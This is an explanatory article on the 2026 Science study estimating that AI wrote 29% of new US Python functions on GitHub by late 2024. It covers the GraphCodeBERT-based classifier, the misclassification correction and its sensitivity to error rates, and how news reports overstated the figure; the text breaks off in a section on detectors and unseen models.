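# The Complexity Science Hub study of AI-written Python code on GitHub: how the 29% figure was made and what it shows

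## What did the study measure, and what did it report?

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) is a study of how much of the Python code on GitHub comes from generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, and at partner universities published it in *Science* in January 2026. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written code from human-written code, and ran it on six years of public contributions by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that developers in the United States contributed at the end of 2024, the figure that made the news.

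### Code on GitHub and the tools that write it

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. According to the 2025 edition of *Octoverse*, GitHub's yearly report, more than 180 million developers use the site, and they pushed nearly 1 billion commits to it that year. A commit is a set of changes saved to a project's history, and can range from a corrected typo to thousands of lines. Each commit includes its author's name, a date and the exact lines that changed, so an outsider can see years later what a developer added to a public project in a given month. A developer who wants to change someone else's project usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, which the people who run the project normally review before merging.

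The study covers only open-source projects on GitHub, whose owners publish the code under terms that let anyone read, use and alter it. Most companies keep the code of their own products in private repositories, which researchers cannot see.

Python is a general-purpose programming language popular in science, data analysis and AI. Programmers divide much of their Python code into functions, which are named, self-contained blocks of code that each do one task, such as working out a delivery date from an order. Programs also import libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts or querying a database. The researchers classify functions as AI-written or human-written, count commits to measure a developer's output, and look at libraries to judge whether a developer is moving into new kinds of work.

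The coding tools of the period run on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained to predict text. Because code is text, an LLM can continue a half-finished program or write one from a description. GitHub released a preview of its own tool, Copilot, in June 2021 and opened it to all developers a year later. Copilot suggests the next lines while the developer types. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let developers describe a problem in ordinary words and copy the answer from the chat. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023, and rival companies released comparable models around the same time. Daniotti et al. (2026) find abrupt rises in the AI-written share of American functions at each of these points.

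With tools of this kind, a developer accepts a suggestion or pastes in an answer and commits the result under their own name. GitHub's records don't show where the lines came from, so the researchers needed a classifier. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and make changes themselves and often submit whole commits or pull requests, tend to leave a visible trace, but they became common only after the period the study covers.

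### The authors and the versions of the paper

The paper has four authors. Simone Daniotti, the lead author, did the work as part of a PhD at the Complexity Science Hub and has since moved to Utrecht, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Johannes Wachs is an associate professor at Corvinus University of Budapest and a member of the Hub's faculty. Xiangnan Feng works at the Hub. Frank Neffke leads its research group on transforming economies and is a professor at IT:U, a new technical university in Linz. Austrian and Hungarian public research funds paid for the work. The authors declare no competing interests, whereas many of the figures in this field come from companies that sell coding tools.

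The authors posted a preprint, a version made public before peer review, in June 2025 and submitted the paper to *Science* on 19 June. They posted a revised preprint in November. *Science* accepted the paper on 29 December 2025, published it online on 22 January 2026 and printed it in the 19 February issue.

The figures changed between the first preprint and the published paper. The Stack's *US devs most likely to use AI to write code*, a news report on the preprint, gives an American share of 30.1%, from 80 million commits by 200,000 developers between 2018 and 2024. The published paper gives 29%, from a much smaller dataset of 31 million commits by 160,097 developers, starting in 2019. The estimates of monetary value changed more than the share did. The almost $96 billion in The Stack's headline was the top of the preprint's range and assumed the larger productivity effects found in controlled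 trials. The published figures supersede those in the preprint, including the 30.1% and the 80 million commits.

### What went into the dataset

For the United States, Daniotti et al. gathered every commit that 100,097 GitHub users made to open-source Python projects. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they drew a random sample of 2,000 developers per country for each of six years. These samples add up to 60,000, which brings the total to 160,097. They sampled to limit the computing required, according to the preprint. The American estimate therefore rests on far more code than any of the others.

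The team assigned developers to countries using the location users enter in their GitHub profiles. In the preprint, the team compares these entries with locations derived from internet addresses and reports a close match at the country level. The study leaves out developers who leave the field blank.

The commits run from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024. This period starts more than two years before Copilot, when almost no one was using AI to write functions, and ends before coding agents became widely used. The researchers classified 5 million functions extracted from the 31 million commits, so at most one commit in six can have contributed to the 29%.

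The gap arises partly because many commits change only documentation, settings, or code outside any function. The authors also left out small edits. They counted a function only if the commit created it or substantially changed it, which in the preprint means that more than 80% of its lines were new or altered. Fixing one faulty line in a long function would therefore not affect the estimate, whether the developer used ChatGPT or did it by hand. The 29% describes the origin of new and substantially rewritten functions, each counted once regardless of length or importance.

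The authors have released the data behind these estimates as *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). The archive lists an AI score for each function, with coded identifiers in place of user names, and quarterly counts of each developer's commits and libraries. Other researchers can use it to recompute the averages and regressions. It does not include the contents of the repositories, so they would have to collect the code again to run a different classifier over the 5 million functions.

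### The main results

After correcting for the classifier's errors, Daniotti et al. estimate that AI wrote 29% of American Python functions at the end of 2024, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, adds figures of 15% for Russia and 12% for China. Among American developers, the share was 37% for newcomers to GitHub and 27% for the most experienced users, and it did not differ between men and women. A rise in a developer's AI share from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. All of that gain came from experienced developers, who also tried more new combinations of libraries. Daniotti et al. estimate that the extra code is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year to the United States.

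### How the claim changed as it travelled

The headline result covers only Python functions that developers in the United States contributed to open-source projects on GitHub at the end of 2024. Few retellings include all of these limits, and the paper itself is imprecise about the date. Its abstract begins the key sentence with "Currently", although the paper appeared almost thirteen months after the last commit in the dataset. The summary in the data archive uses "Today".

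The press release's headline went further, turning Python functions into "new software code" and dropping the country. Its opening paragraph dates the 29% to "early 2025", but the summary just below gives the end of 2024 and Neffke, in a quotation, gives the last quarter of 2024, both of which match the paper. The wrong date may come from Wachs's remark in the release that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came out "after our data ends in early 2025", where "in early 2025" could refer to the models or to the data. The release also rounds 29% up generously to "around one-third". News reports often repeat another number that comes from the release, an American share of about 5% in 2022, which does not appear in the text of the paper.

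Trade and news sites mostly worked from the press release and repeated its faults. Inavate's *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code* added the word "all" in its headline and kept the date "early 2025". TUN's *AI Now Writes Nearly One-Third of New Code, Global Study Finds* gives both dates, a few paragraphs apart. Its headline also makes an American figure look like a global one, although the share was below a quarter in each of the other five countries.

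Other reporters were more careful. In *AI in software dev*, a report for the German technology site heise, Masiero kept to Python and gave the right period, but still wrote that AI "now" produces almost 30% of the Python code in the American software industry. The study sampled people who publish code on GitHub, including students, scientists and hobbyists as well as professionals, rather than the software industry. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* got the date right and warned that the low Russian and Chinese figures had probably changed in the year since.

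Of these changes, the step from Python to software in general matters most. The authors use an estimate that Python makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub. They argue that their figure may hold more widely, because Microsoft and Amazon have reported similar shares for their own code. That argument relies on the similarity between the numbers, and the study did not measure any other language or any private code.

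The word "written" is also ambiguous. The authors describe their target in one place as code that AI generated and in another as code written with substantial AI assistance, and the news reports alternate between "written by" and "with the help of". The classifier uses only the finished text of a function, which doesn't show how much thought or correction a developer put in before saving it. "AI-written" is therefore best read as "looks like the output of an LLM".

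### Why the figure is now historical

AI coding had already changed by the time the paper came out. Neffke said in the press release that its economic impact had probably grown since the analysis. A week after publication, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that some engineers at the two companies no longer wrote code by hand. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

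GitHub has changed as well. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python as the most used language on the site. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published in October, records new highs for commits and pushes and links them to developers who build with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that an agent began 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the twelve months to the end of September. That is about 108 million a month, two and a half times the monthly average in the previous year's report.

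The difference between 29% in 2024 and 40% in 2026 does not measure the growth of AI coding, because the two figures count different things. The 29% is a share of American Python functions, while GitHub's later figure counts pull requests, which can each hold one function or hundreds. GitHub's count also covers every language and country, and it includes only work that an agent started, so it leaves out code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot and submits personally. The later numbers show that developers now use AI in ways that barely existed when the study's data ended. Neither those numbers nor the 29% show what share of American Python functions AI writes today.

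## How does the classifier tell AI-written Python from human-written Python?

The 29% figure depends on a classifier that takes the text of a Python function and returns the probability that AI wrote it. Daniotti et al. built it by training a small language model on functions known to be written by either people or LLMs. Any evidence of a function's origin has to come from its variable names, layout, comments and the small choices programmers make about how to do a task.

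### Why detectors built for prose fail on code

Many detectors of AI-written prose measure how predictable the text is. An LLM generates one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time and favours tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so a passage made up almost entirely of such tokens is suspect. This test works badly on code because the code people write is predictable too. Nearly every Python function starts with "def", and the language's grammar dictates many of the symbols that follow. Ye, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* that more than 70% of the tokens in code had an entropy below 1, meaning there was little doubt about what would come next. Leading prose detectors scored about 32% lower on code.

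Ye and colleagues proposed a different test, in which they ask an LLM to rewrite a piece of code and measure how much it changes. LLMs tend to leave AI-written code almost unchanged and to alter human-written code more. The method needs no labelled examples, but it works best with several rewrites of each piece of code, and Ye and colleagues settled on four. For the 5 million functions in the GitHub study, that would have required 20 million requests to an LLM.

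Daniotti et al. used a less demanding method, taken from GPTSniffer, a detector for Java code. In *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) first tried two detectors made for prose. GPTZero labelled 64 of 100 snippets correctly and OpenAI's Text Classifier 61 of 100, when guessing would get about 50. GPTZero also highlighted the standard first line of almost every Java program as possible AI writing. Nguyen and colleagues then took CodeBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on code, and trained it further on snippets labelled "human" or "ChatGPT" to make GPTSniffer. It labelled 99 of 100 snippets correctly in the comparison with each prose detector.

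The GitHub study applies the same recipe to Python, with a newer model in place of CodeBERT. (The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* describes GPTSniffer as a detector of JavaScript, which is a slip, since Java is a different language.)

### The human examples

For the human class, Daniotti et al. used Python functions that developers had put on GitHub in 2018, before capable coding models existed. With some later additions, the class has about 4,000 functions, according to the preprint.

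The researchers added human-written functions from "the HumanEval datasets for the years 2022 and 2024", identified in the preprint as HumanEval and HumanEval-X, because programming style changes over time. If all the human examples dated from 2018 and all the AI examples came from models released years later, the classifier could learn to separate old code from new code. It would then label code that a person wrote in an up-to-date style in 2024 as AI-written.

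These sets can't do much to solve the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with solutions, to test coding models. The problems are exercises in algorithms, reasoning and simple mathematics, unlike much of what developers put on GitHub. *CodeGeeX* (2023) extended HumanEval into HumanEval-X with hand-written solutions in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, so HumanEval-X probably adds little or no new Python. If so, only about 4% of the human examples are later than 2018, and none are later than 2021. The human class is in effect a sample of how people wrote Python in 2018.

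### The AI examples

Nobody had labelled the AI-written functions on GitHub, so the researchers had to generate their own. They wanted these to do the same jobs as the human-written functions, because if the human examples had come from web servers and the AI examples from textbook exercises, the classifier could have scored well just by recognising the subject.

Most of Nguyen and colleagues' human-written examples were solutions to exercises in a Java textbook, so they got matching AI-written examples by giving ChatGPT the text of each exercise. Functions on GitHub don't come with exercises, so Daniotti et al. used two LLMs to produce the AI-written versions. The first reads a human-written function and describes in English what it does, what input it takes and what output it returns. The second receives only this description and writes a function to match it.

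An invented example shows what this does to a function. Suppose that a developer wrote the following in 2018:

```python
def avg(f):
    n = t = 0
    for l in open(f):
        t += len(l.split())
        n += 1
    return t / n
```

The first LLM might describe it like this: "The function takes the path of a text file and returns the average number of words per line." From that sentence, the second LLM might produce:

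```python
def average_words_per_line(file_path):
    """Return the average number of words per line in a text file."""
    total_words = 0
    line_count = 0
    with open(file_path, "r") as file:
        for line in file:
            total_words += len(line.split())
            line_count += 1
    if line_count == 0:
        return 0
    return total_words / line_count
```

Both functions give the same answer for any file that contains text. The second has long descriptive names, a line of documentation and a check for an empty file, which would crash the first. It has none of the first's one-letter names because the description didn't mention them. The pair goes into the training data with the first labelled human and the second labelled AI, and they differ mostly in style.

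Daniotti et al. say they used two LLMs to keep lightly edited human code out of the AI class. The second LLM never receives the original code, whereas a single LLM doing both steps in one conversation would still have it available when writing the new version. Its rewrites would repeat many of the original's variable names and loops, so the same features would appear under both labels and the classifier would have less to learn from. Two separate conversations with the same model would presumably also work. In the rewriting test of Ye and colleagues, the LLM explains the code and then rewrites it with the original in view, because they want to know how closely the rewrite follows the original.

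The preprint names three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, as the generators. The researchers told each model that it was an expert Python programmer and asked for code without explanations. The AI class therefore contains only code that these models wrote in a single attempt from a tidy description. A developer who accepts Copilot's suggestions line by line, or reworks ChatGPT's answer before saving it, produces a mix of human and AI writing. The researchers later tested the classifier on newer models, including some from other companies, and on code from real conversations, where it was somewhat less accurate.

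### From a function to a list of numbers

GraphCodeBERT replaces CodeBERT. Guo, Ren and colleagues developed it largely at Microsoft (*GraphCodeBERT*, 2020). The model turns a function into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that functions with similar features get similar lists. It can draw on three kinds of information.

The tokens are the code itself, cut into names, symbols and parts of names. The comments are notes in ordinary language, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The data flow is a graph that shows where the value of each variable comes from. Guo and colleagues give the example v = max_value − min_value. The name "v" is uninformative, but the graph has arrows to it from max_value and min_value. In the invented function above, an arrow runs from "line" to "total_words", because the program adds the words in each line to the total. The human version has the same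 arrow between "l" and "t", because renaming a variable doesn't change the graph.

Guo and colleagues trained the model on 2.3 million documented functions in six programming languages, before anyone used it to detect AI-written code. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and had the model predict the originals from the context. They also removed some of the arrows in the data flow and had the model predict those. To do these tasks well, a model has to learn a lot about how code normally fits together.

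One test in the GraphCodeBERT paper shows what data flow contributes. The researchers took a short function that calculates the sum and the mean of some numbers and returns the sum, as its comment says. They then changed one letter so that the function returned the mean, which made the comment false. GraphCodeBERT's probability that the comment matched the code fell from 0.66 to 0.46. A version of the model without data flow still gave a probability of 0.86 after the change.

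It's less clear how much data flow helps to detect AI-written code. When Guo and colleagues removed it in a code-search test, the score fell only from 71.3% to 69.3%, the same as CodeBERT's. It's also unclear whether the GitHub study used data flow directly. Daniotti et al. list it among the inputs, but the technical details in the preprint describe only how functions were split into tokens and don't mention building a graph for each one. Data flow may have entered only through what GraphCodeBERT learned in its original training.

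The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Twelve successive layers then adjust each list based on the others, so that the numbers for "total_words" come to reflect how the function uses it. The model also puts a special marker, which doesn't represent any code, at the front of the sequence. After the last layer, the marker's 768 numbers serve as a summary of the whole function.

### From the numbers to a probability

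To turn GraphCodeBERT into a detector, the authors added one more layer. This layer multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, once to get a score for "AI" and once, with different weights, to get a score for "human". If the two scores are *a* and *h*, the probability that AI wrote the function is

*p* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*h*).

Scores of 2 for AI and −1 for human, for instance, give a probability of 0.95. Equal scores give 0.5.

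At first the new weights are arbitrary, and so are the probabilities. Training corrects the weights using a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. If AI wrote the function and the classifier gave that a probability of 0.95, the penalty is about 0.05. If it gave a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3. After each batch of 32 functions, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. This process changes GraphCodeBERT's own weights as well as those of the new layer, so the 768 numbers come to emphasise whatever separates the two classes over features that matter only for other tasks.

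According to the preprint, the researchers randomly chose 80% of the labelled functions for training and kept the other 20% for evaluation. They trained the classifier for ten passes through the training set, tested it on the evaluation set after each pass, and kept the version that performed best. The classifier reads at most the first 512 tokens of a function, so it classifies longer functions by their beginning.

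Four thousand human examples is a small number for this field. The detector in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) learned from 288,000 pairs of human and ChatGPT functions in Python alone. Daniotti et al. needed far fewer because GraphCodeBERT had already learned a lot about code and only had to learn to distinguish the classes. GraphCodeBERT builds on CodeBERT, whose underlying design has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), according to *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022). That is tiny for a language model today, which makes it practical to classify millions of functions.

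### What a score of 0.96 means

On functions held out from training, the classifier reached a ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96. The classifier gives each function a probability of being AI-written, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cutoff above which a function counts as AI-written. Lowering the cutoff catches more AI-written functions but also flags more human-written ones by mistake. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate, the share of AI-written functions flagged, against the false positive rate, the share of human-written functions flagged, at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses.

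The area also means that if one AI-written and one human-written function are picked at random from the held-out set, the classifier gives the AI-written one the higher probability about 96% of the time.

The ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not mean that the classifier labels 96% of functions correctly. A classifier that gave every human-written function a 0.6 probability of being AI-written, and every AI-written function 0.9, would have a perfect ROC AUC of 1. Yet with a cutoff of 0.5, it would label all the human code as AI. To estimate the share of AI-written code, the researchers also need the classifier's two error rates, which they use to correct the raw detections.

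The published paper adds an "Average Rate of True positives of 0.95". Read literally, this means that the classifier catches 95% of AI-written functions. But the preprint reports an average precision of 0.969 in the same place, so the 0.95 could be a revised, loosely named version of that figure. Average precision is a different measure, which summarises how many of the flagged functions really are AI-written as the cutoff changes.

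The 0.96 is probably slightly too high, for two reasons. The smaller one is that the authors used the evaluation set to choose the best of ten versions, then reported the score on the same set. The preprint describes no third set of functions beyond the training and evaluation sets. With only ten versions to choose from, this should raise the score only slightly.

The other reason is that the held-out functions come from the same sources as the training functions. The human ones are from GitHub in 2018 and HumanEval, and the same three models wrote the AI ones from the same instructions. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with GPTSniffer show how much this can matter. When they trained and tested it on textbook exercises, each with a human and a ChatGPT solution, its accuracy was 99% or 100%. When they mixed in snippets from elsewhere and split the mixture at random, accuracy was between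 90% and 96%, depending on how they cleaned the code. When they trained it on the textbook exercises alone and tested it on unrelated snippets, accuracy fell to 62%.

In that last test, GPTSniffer correctly labelled all 120 ChatGPT snippets, but it also labelled three-quarters of the 120 human snippets as ChatGPT's work. It had apparently learned to recognise human solutions to one textbook's exercises and to treat all other code as AI-written. Such false positives would be serious in the GitHub study, where most of the code is human-written, because they would inflate the estimate of AI-written code.

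Daniotti et al. are in a better position, because most of their human examples come from GitHub, as does the code they wanted to classify. The match is good for the early years of the data and gets weaker towards 2024, as human style moves away from that of 2018 and developers turn to models that weren't among the three generators. Their held-out test contains almost nothing from the later period, so the 0.96 was measured under conditions close to those of training. That is a common limitation. *AICD Bench* (2026), a collection of harder tests for such detectors, criticizes most studies for introducing a new detector together with a dataset made to suit it, often with few programming languages and few LLMs.

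Outsiders can examine the classifier's mistakes because the archive *Data from* includes a file of labelled functions, with the code, the true label and the classifier's prediction for each.

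## How do the classifier's detections become a figure of 29%?

The researchers turned the classifier's probabilities into a national share by deciding which functions to count and then correcting for the classifier's mistakes.

### Which functions enter the count

The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* counts a function only if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines. A new function always counts, but a developer has to change at least nine lines of an existing ten-line function for it to count.

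The rule suits a classifier that reads whole functions. If a developer changes two lines of a function that a colleague wrote in 2017, the classifier's output will mostly reflect the colleague's code.

But it also removes small edits, which Copilot often helps with, and the count excludes code outside functions. These omissions distort the share only if developers use AI more or less for such work than for whole functions, which the study did not measure.

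The 29% is therefore a share of the functions that were new or almost entirely rewritten, not of all the Python on GitHub. Most of the Python already there was written before the AI tools existed, so the AI-written share of the total must have been lower.

The 29% is a share of functions, and each function counts once, so a developer who commits 500 functions affects the result 50 times as much as one who commits 10. It is not the proportion of developers who used AI or the typical developer's share of AI-written functions. The share of lines could also be different. In the invented pair of word-counting functions above, the AI version has eleven lines and the human version has six. If those lengths were typical, the 29% of functions written by AI would contain 43% of the lines.

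### The correction formula

Let *y* be the AI share, which the researchers want to know, and *d* the share of functions that the classifier flags. The flagged functions come from two groups. The classifier flags AI-written functions at the true positive rate, *t*, and human-written functions at the false positive rate, *f*. Adding the groups together gives

*d* = *t* × *y* + *f* × (1 − *y*).

This is the law of total probability: the overall chance of a detection is the chance within each group, weighted by the size of the group. The researchers know *d* from running the classifier on GitHub, and they estimate *t* and *f* from functions whose origin they know. That leaves *y* as the only unknown, and rearranging gives

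*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Subtracting *f* in the numerator removes the detections that would occur even if people had written everything. Dividing by *t* − *f* scales up the remainder to allow for the AI-written functions that the classifier missed.

The preprint defines *d* as the frequency of detections, which implies a yes-or-no label for each function, but it also describes averaging the classifier's probabilities. The formula works in both cases if the researchers measure *d*, *t* and *f* the same way. With averaged probabilities, *t* is the classifier's mean probability for AI-written functions and *f* is its mean probability for human-written ones.

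Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears (1 − *f*) "specificity". *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the correction from the law of total probability, as the preprint does. Machine learning researchers call it the adjusted count method, the name used in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that checks language models for authoritarian leanings.

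The formula breaks down if *t* and *f* are equal, because a test that flags sick and healthy people equally often carries no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the difference between the rates is small. With a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, an error of one percentage point in the detected share would move the answer by five points. With rates of 95% and 10%, it would move the answer by only 1.2 points. This classifier appears accurate enough to avoid that problem, but errors in the rates themselves are a larger danger.

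### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative. The main text of the published paper does not give a false positive rate, and the label on its 0.95 figure for true positives is unclear.

Suppose that American developers contribute 10,000 functions, of which AI wrote 2,900. With a true positive rate of 95%, the classifier flags 2,755 of them. With a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 710 of the 7,100 human-written functions. That makes 3,465 detections, or 34.65%. The formula then recovers the correct share:

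(34.65% − 10%) / (95% − 10%) = 29%.

If the classifier still flags 34.65% of the functions but its real false positive rate on GitHub code is 15%, more of the detections are mistakes, and the AI share is 24.6%. If the real rate is 5%, the AI share is 32.9%.

The same error distorts the estimate more when the AI share is low. The table repeats the calculation for two detected shares, which give AI shares of 12% (the published figure for China) and 5% when the false positive rate is 10%.

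| Detected share | AI share if the false positive rate is 5% | AI share if it is 10% | AI share if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.65% | 32.9% | 29% | 24.6% |
| 20.2% | 16.9% | 12% | 6.5% |
| 14.25% | 10.3% | 5% | −0.9% |

An error of five points in the false positive rate changes the 29% figure by about a seventh of its value and the 12% figure by almost half. It can double the 5% figure or reduce it to zero. When AI writes 5% of 10,000 functions, the classifier flags 475 AI-written functions and 950 human-written ones, so two-thirds of its detections are false, compared with a fifth when AI writes 29%.

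*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Only about one report in a thousand is relevant, so even a very good classifier would produce more false detections than true ones, and the corrected count would be meaningless. The researchers therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial filter had selected, about 78% of which were relevant. The GitHub study has no comparable filter, so its lowest shares are its least reliable.

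The last cell of the table is negative, which is impossible for a real share. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, this happens whenever the detected share is below the assumed false positive rate. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, but that pushes averages up because it removes errors in only one direction. Daniotti et al. seem to have left them in, since the preprint's chart of estimated AI shares for 2019, by length of time on GitHub, has a scale from −4% to 8%.

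An error in the false positive rate changes the differences between countries' shares much less than the shares themselves. If the rate is wrong by the same amount for the United States and China, the American lead in the table stays between 16 and 18 percentage points. The ratio of the American share to the Chinese one varies more, from about 2 at a false positive rate of 5% to 2.4 at 10% and almost 4 at 15%.

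An error in the true positive rate matters less than one in the false positive rate. If the classifier catches 85% of AI-written functions, not 95%, the 29% becomes 32.9%. This ten-point error produces the same change as a five-point error in the false positive rate. The lower true positive rate also raises every share in the table's middle column, low or high, by the same proportion, about 13%.

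### The American curve from 2019 to 2024

The preprint puts the American share at 0% in 2020, and the published paper puts it at 29% at the end of 2024. The Complexity Science Hub's press release gives about 5% for 2022. The estimated share rises in steps after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The zero for 2020 is a useful check on the method, because hardly anyone was using AI to write functions then and almost every detection was a false positive. If the classifier had flagged 15% of the human-written code on GitHub while the researchers assumed a false positive rate of 10%, the corrected share would have been about 6%. A result near zero suggests that the assumed rate was about right for code from that time.

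The correction uses one pair of error rates for all six years, although the false positive rate may have changed over that time. If people's own code came to look more like an LLM's, the false positive rate would have risen, and the formula would have counted the extra mistakes as AI use. With the illustrative rates, this could not plausibly explain the whole American figure of 29%, since the false positive rate would have had to climb from 10% to almost 35%. But a rise from 10% to 14.25% would be enough to produce the 5% figure for 2022 without any AI-written code.

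The steps in the curve are evidence against a drift in programming habits as the main cause. Habits usually change gradually, and there is no obvious reason for them to change abruptly just when companies release new models. The timing supports the idea that the classifier is detecting real AI use, but it can't show whether the final level is 25% or 33%.

The 5% could also be too low. In 2022 most AI-written functions probably came from Copilot, which then ran on an older OpenAI model, but the classifier was trained on output from GPT-3.5-turbo and later models. If the classifier caught only 70% of Copilot's functions, a detected share of 14.25% would mean an AI share of about 7%. The press release's comparison of 5% with 29% shows rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence that the share grew almost sixfold, because the ratio depends heavily on the smaller number.

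### What the confidence intervals leave out

Daniotti et al. plot their estimates with 95% confidence intervals, and the archive *Data from* lists a standard error for each country's corrected share in each year. Both measure how much an estimate might vary by chance. Chance has little effect on the United States estimate, because the researchers collected every commit by the 100,097 developers there. If the classifier had labelled 100,000 American functions from the last quarter of 2024, random variation would shift the 29% by only about a third of a percentage point either way. The real margin would be somewhat wider, because functions by the same developer tend to resemble each other. The margins for the other countries are wider still, because the researchers sampled only 2,000 developers per country each year.

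The error rates are uncertain too, because the researchers estimated them from a limited number of labelled functions. They put both rates into the formula as fixed numbers and describe no allowance for this uncertainty. They held out a fifth of their 4,000 human-written examples, which gives about 800 functions for measuring the false positive rate. If the classifier flagged 10% of those 800, the real rate for functions of that kind could easily be between 8% and 12%. That range alone would put the American share between roughly 27% and 31%, a much wider margin than chance variation in the GitHub code produces.

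Other researchers who use the formula allow for this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an LLM judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. They then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time with slightly different error rates drawn from the range consistent with such a small sample, and used the spread of the results as their interval. *AuAu* also allows for it, by resampling the labelled examples along with the main data.

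An interval of this kind doesn't account for differences between the labelled functions and the code on GitHub. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the correction needs unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy for the application at hand. Rates measured on tidy functions that three OpenAI models wrote on request meet this requirement only if the classifier performs equally well on the code that developers committed, in every year and country. A larger labelled set of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not correct any bias caused by those differences.

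### From 30.1% to 29%

The first preprint and the published paper report different headline figures from datasets of very different sizes.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | Published paper, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI share, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Functions classified | 31 million | 5 million |

The number 31 million is easy to misread, because it refers to functions in the preprint and to commits in the paper.

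The main text of the paper does not explain the reductions. The number of developers fell partly because the paper counts from 2019, while the preprint's abstract counts from 2018. Each year adds 2,000 developers for each of the five countries outside the United States, so removing one year removes 10,000. The number of functions per 100 commits also fell, from 39 in the preprint to 16 in the paper, so the researchers probably changed how they selected functions as well as which commits they collected. The 80% threshold comes from the preprint. The paper says only that developers "created or substantially changed" the functions, and the final rule may have been stricter.

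The American share hardly changed despite all this, and the other countries' shares changed by less than two points. Germany fell from 24.3% in the preprint to 23% in the Complexity Science Hub's release, while France rose from 23.2% to 24%. This reversed their order, which is a good reason not to rank them. In the worked example, a 1.3-point change in the false positive rate would lower 30.1% to 29%.

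The stability is more reassuring about the choice of data than about the classifier, because both versions use the same kind of detector and would share its errors.

### Written by AI or with its help

The formula treats every function as either AI-written or human-written, but some are a mixture of the two. The classifier still gives each mixed function a single score, and the more often it flags these functions, the more they add to the total.

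Suppose AI wrote 19% of functions outright, another 20% were mixtures, and people wrote the remaining 61% alone. If the classifier flags 52.5% of the mixtures and the other rates are the same as before, the detected share is again 34.65% and the formula gives 29%. Strictly, 19% of functions are "written by AI", while 39% are "written with AI help". The 29% falls between the two because each mixture counts as half an AI-written function.

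The true proportions are unknown, and the result would be different if the classifier flagged most mixtures or very few. But the example shows why the two phrases mean different things. Some forms of help also leave no trace the classifier can detect. A developer might ask ChatGPT to explain an error or suggest an approach and then write the function personally, and the classifier would probably label it human-written. The share of functions for which developers used AI in some way was therefore probably higher than the share that AI wrote from start to finish, but the study's method can't measure the difference.

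## How far can a detector of AI-written code be trusted on real code?

The correction behind the 29% assumes that the classifier makes mistakes as often on GitHub code as on the labelled functions. But developers used more AI models than the three in the training data, and the way people write Python has changed since 2018. Tests by Daniotti et al. and other researchers give some idea of how much these differences affect the classifier's accuracy.

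### Why errors matter less in an average

In the worked example, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, people wrote a fifth of the functions that the classifier flagged. A flag would therefore be a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating. The classifier can still be used to estimate a national share, because the formula needs only the number of wrong detections to remove them, not which functions they are.

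Averaging over more functions also reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if an error rate is wrong. With the same rates, an estimate from 100 functions could easily be off by 11 percentage points either way, one from 10,000 by about 1 point, and one from a million by about 0.1.

Error rates that vary are worse than constant ones. If the false positive rate rises over time, the results show growth in AI use that didn't happen. If it is higher for beginners' code, beginners appear to use more AI than they do. Outsiders can check the second possibility, because the file of labelled functions in *Data from* has a column for the developer's experience, though it has none for country.

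### Code from other models

Detectors usually miss more of the code written by models they weren't trained on, which makes the estimated AI share too low.

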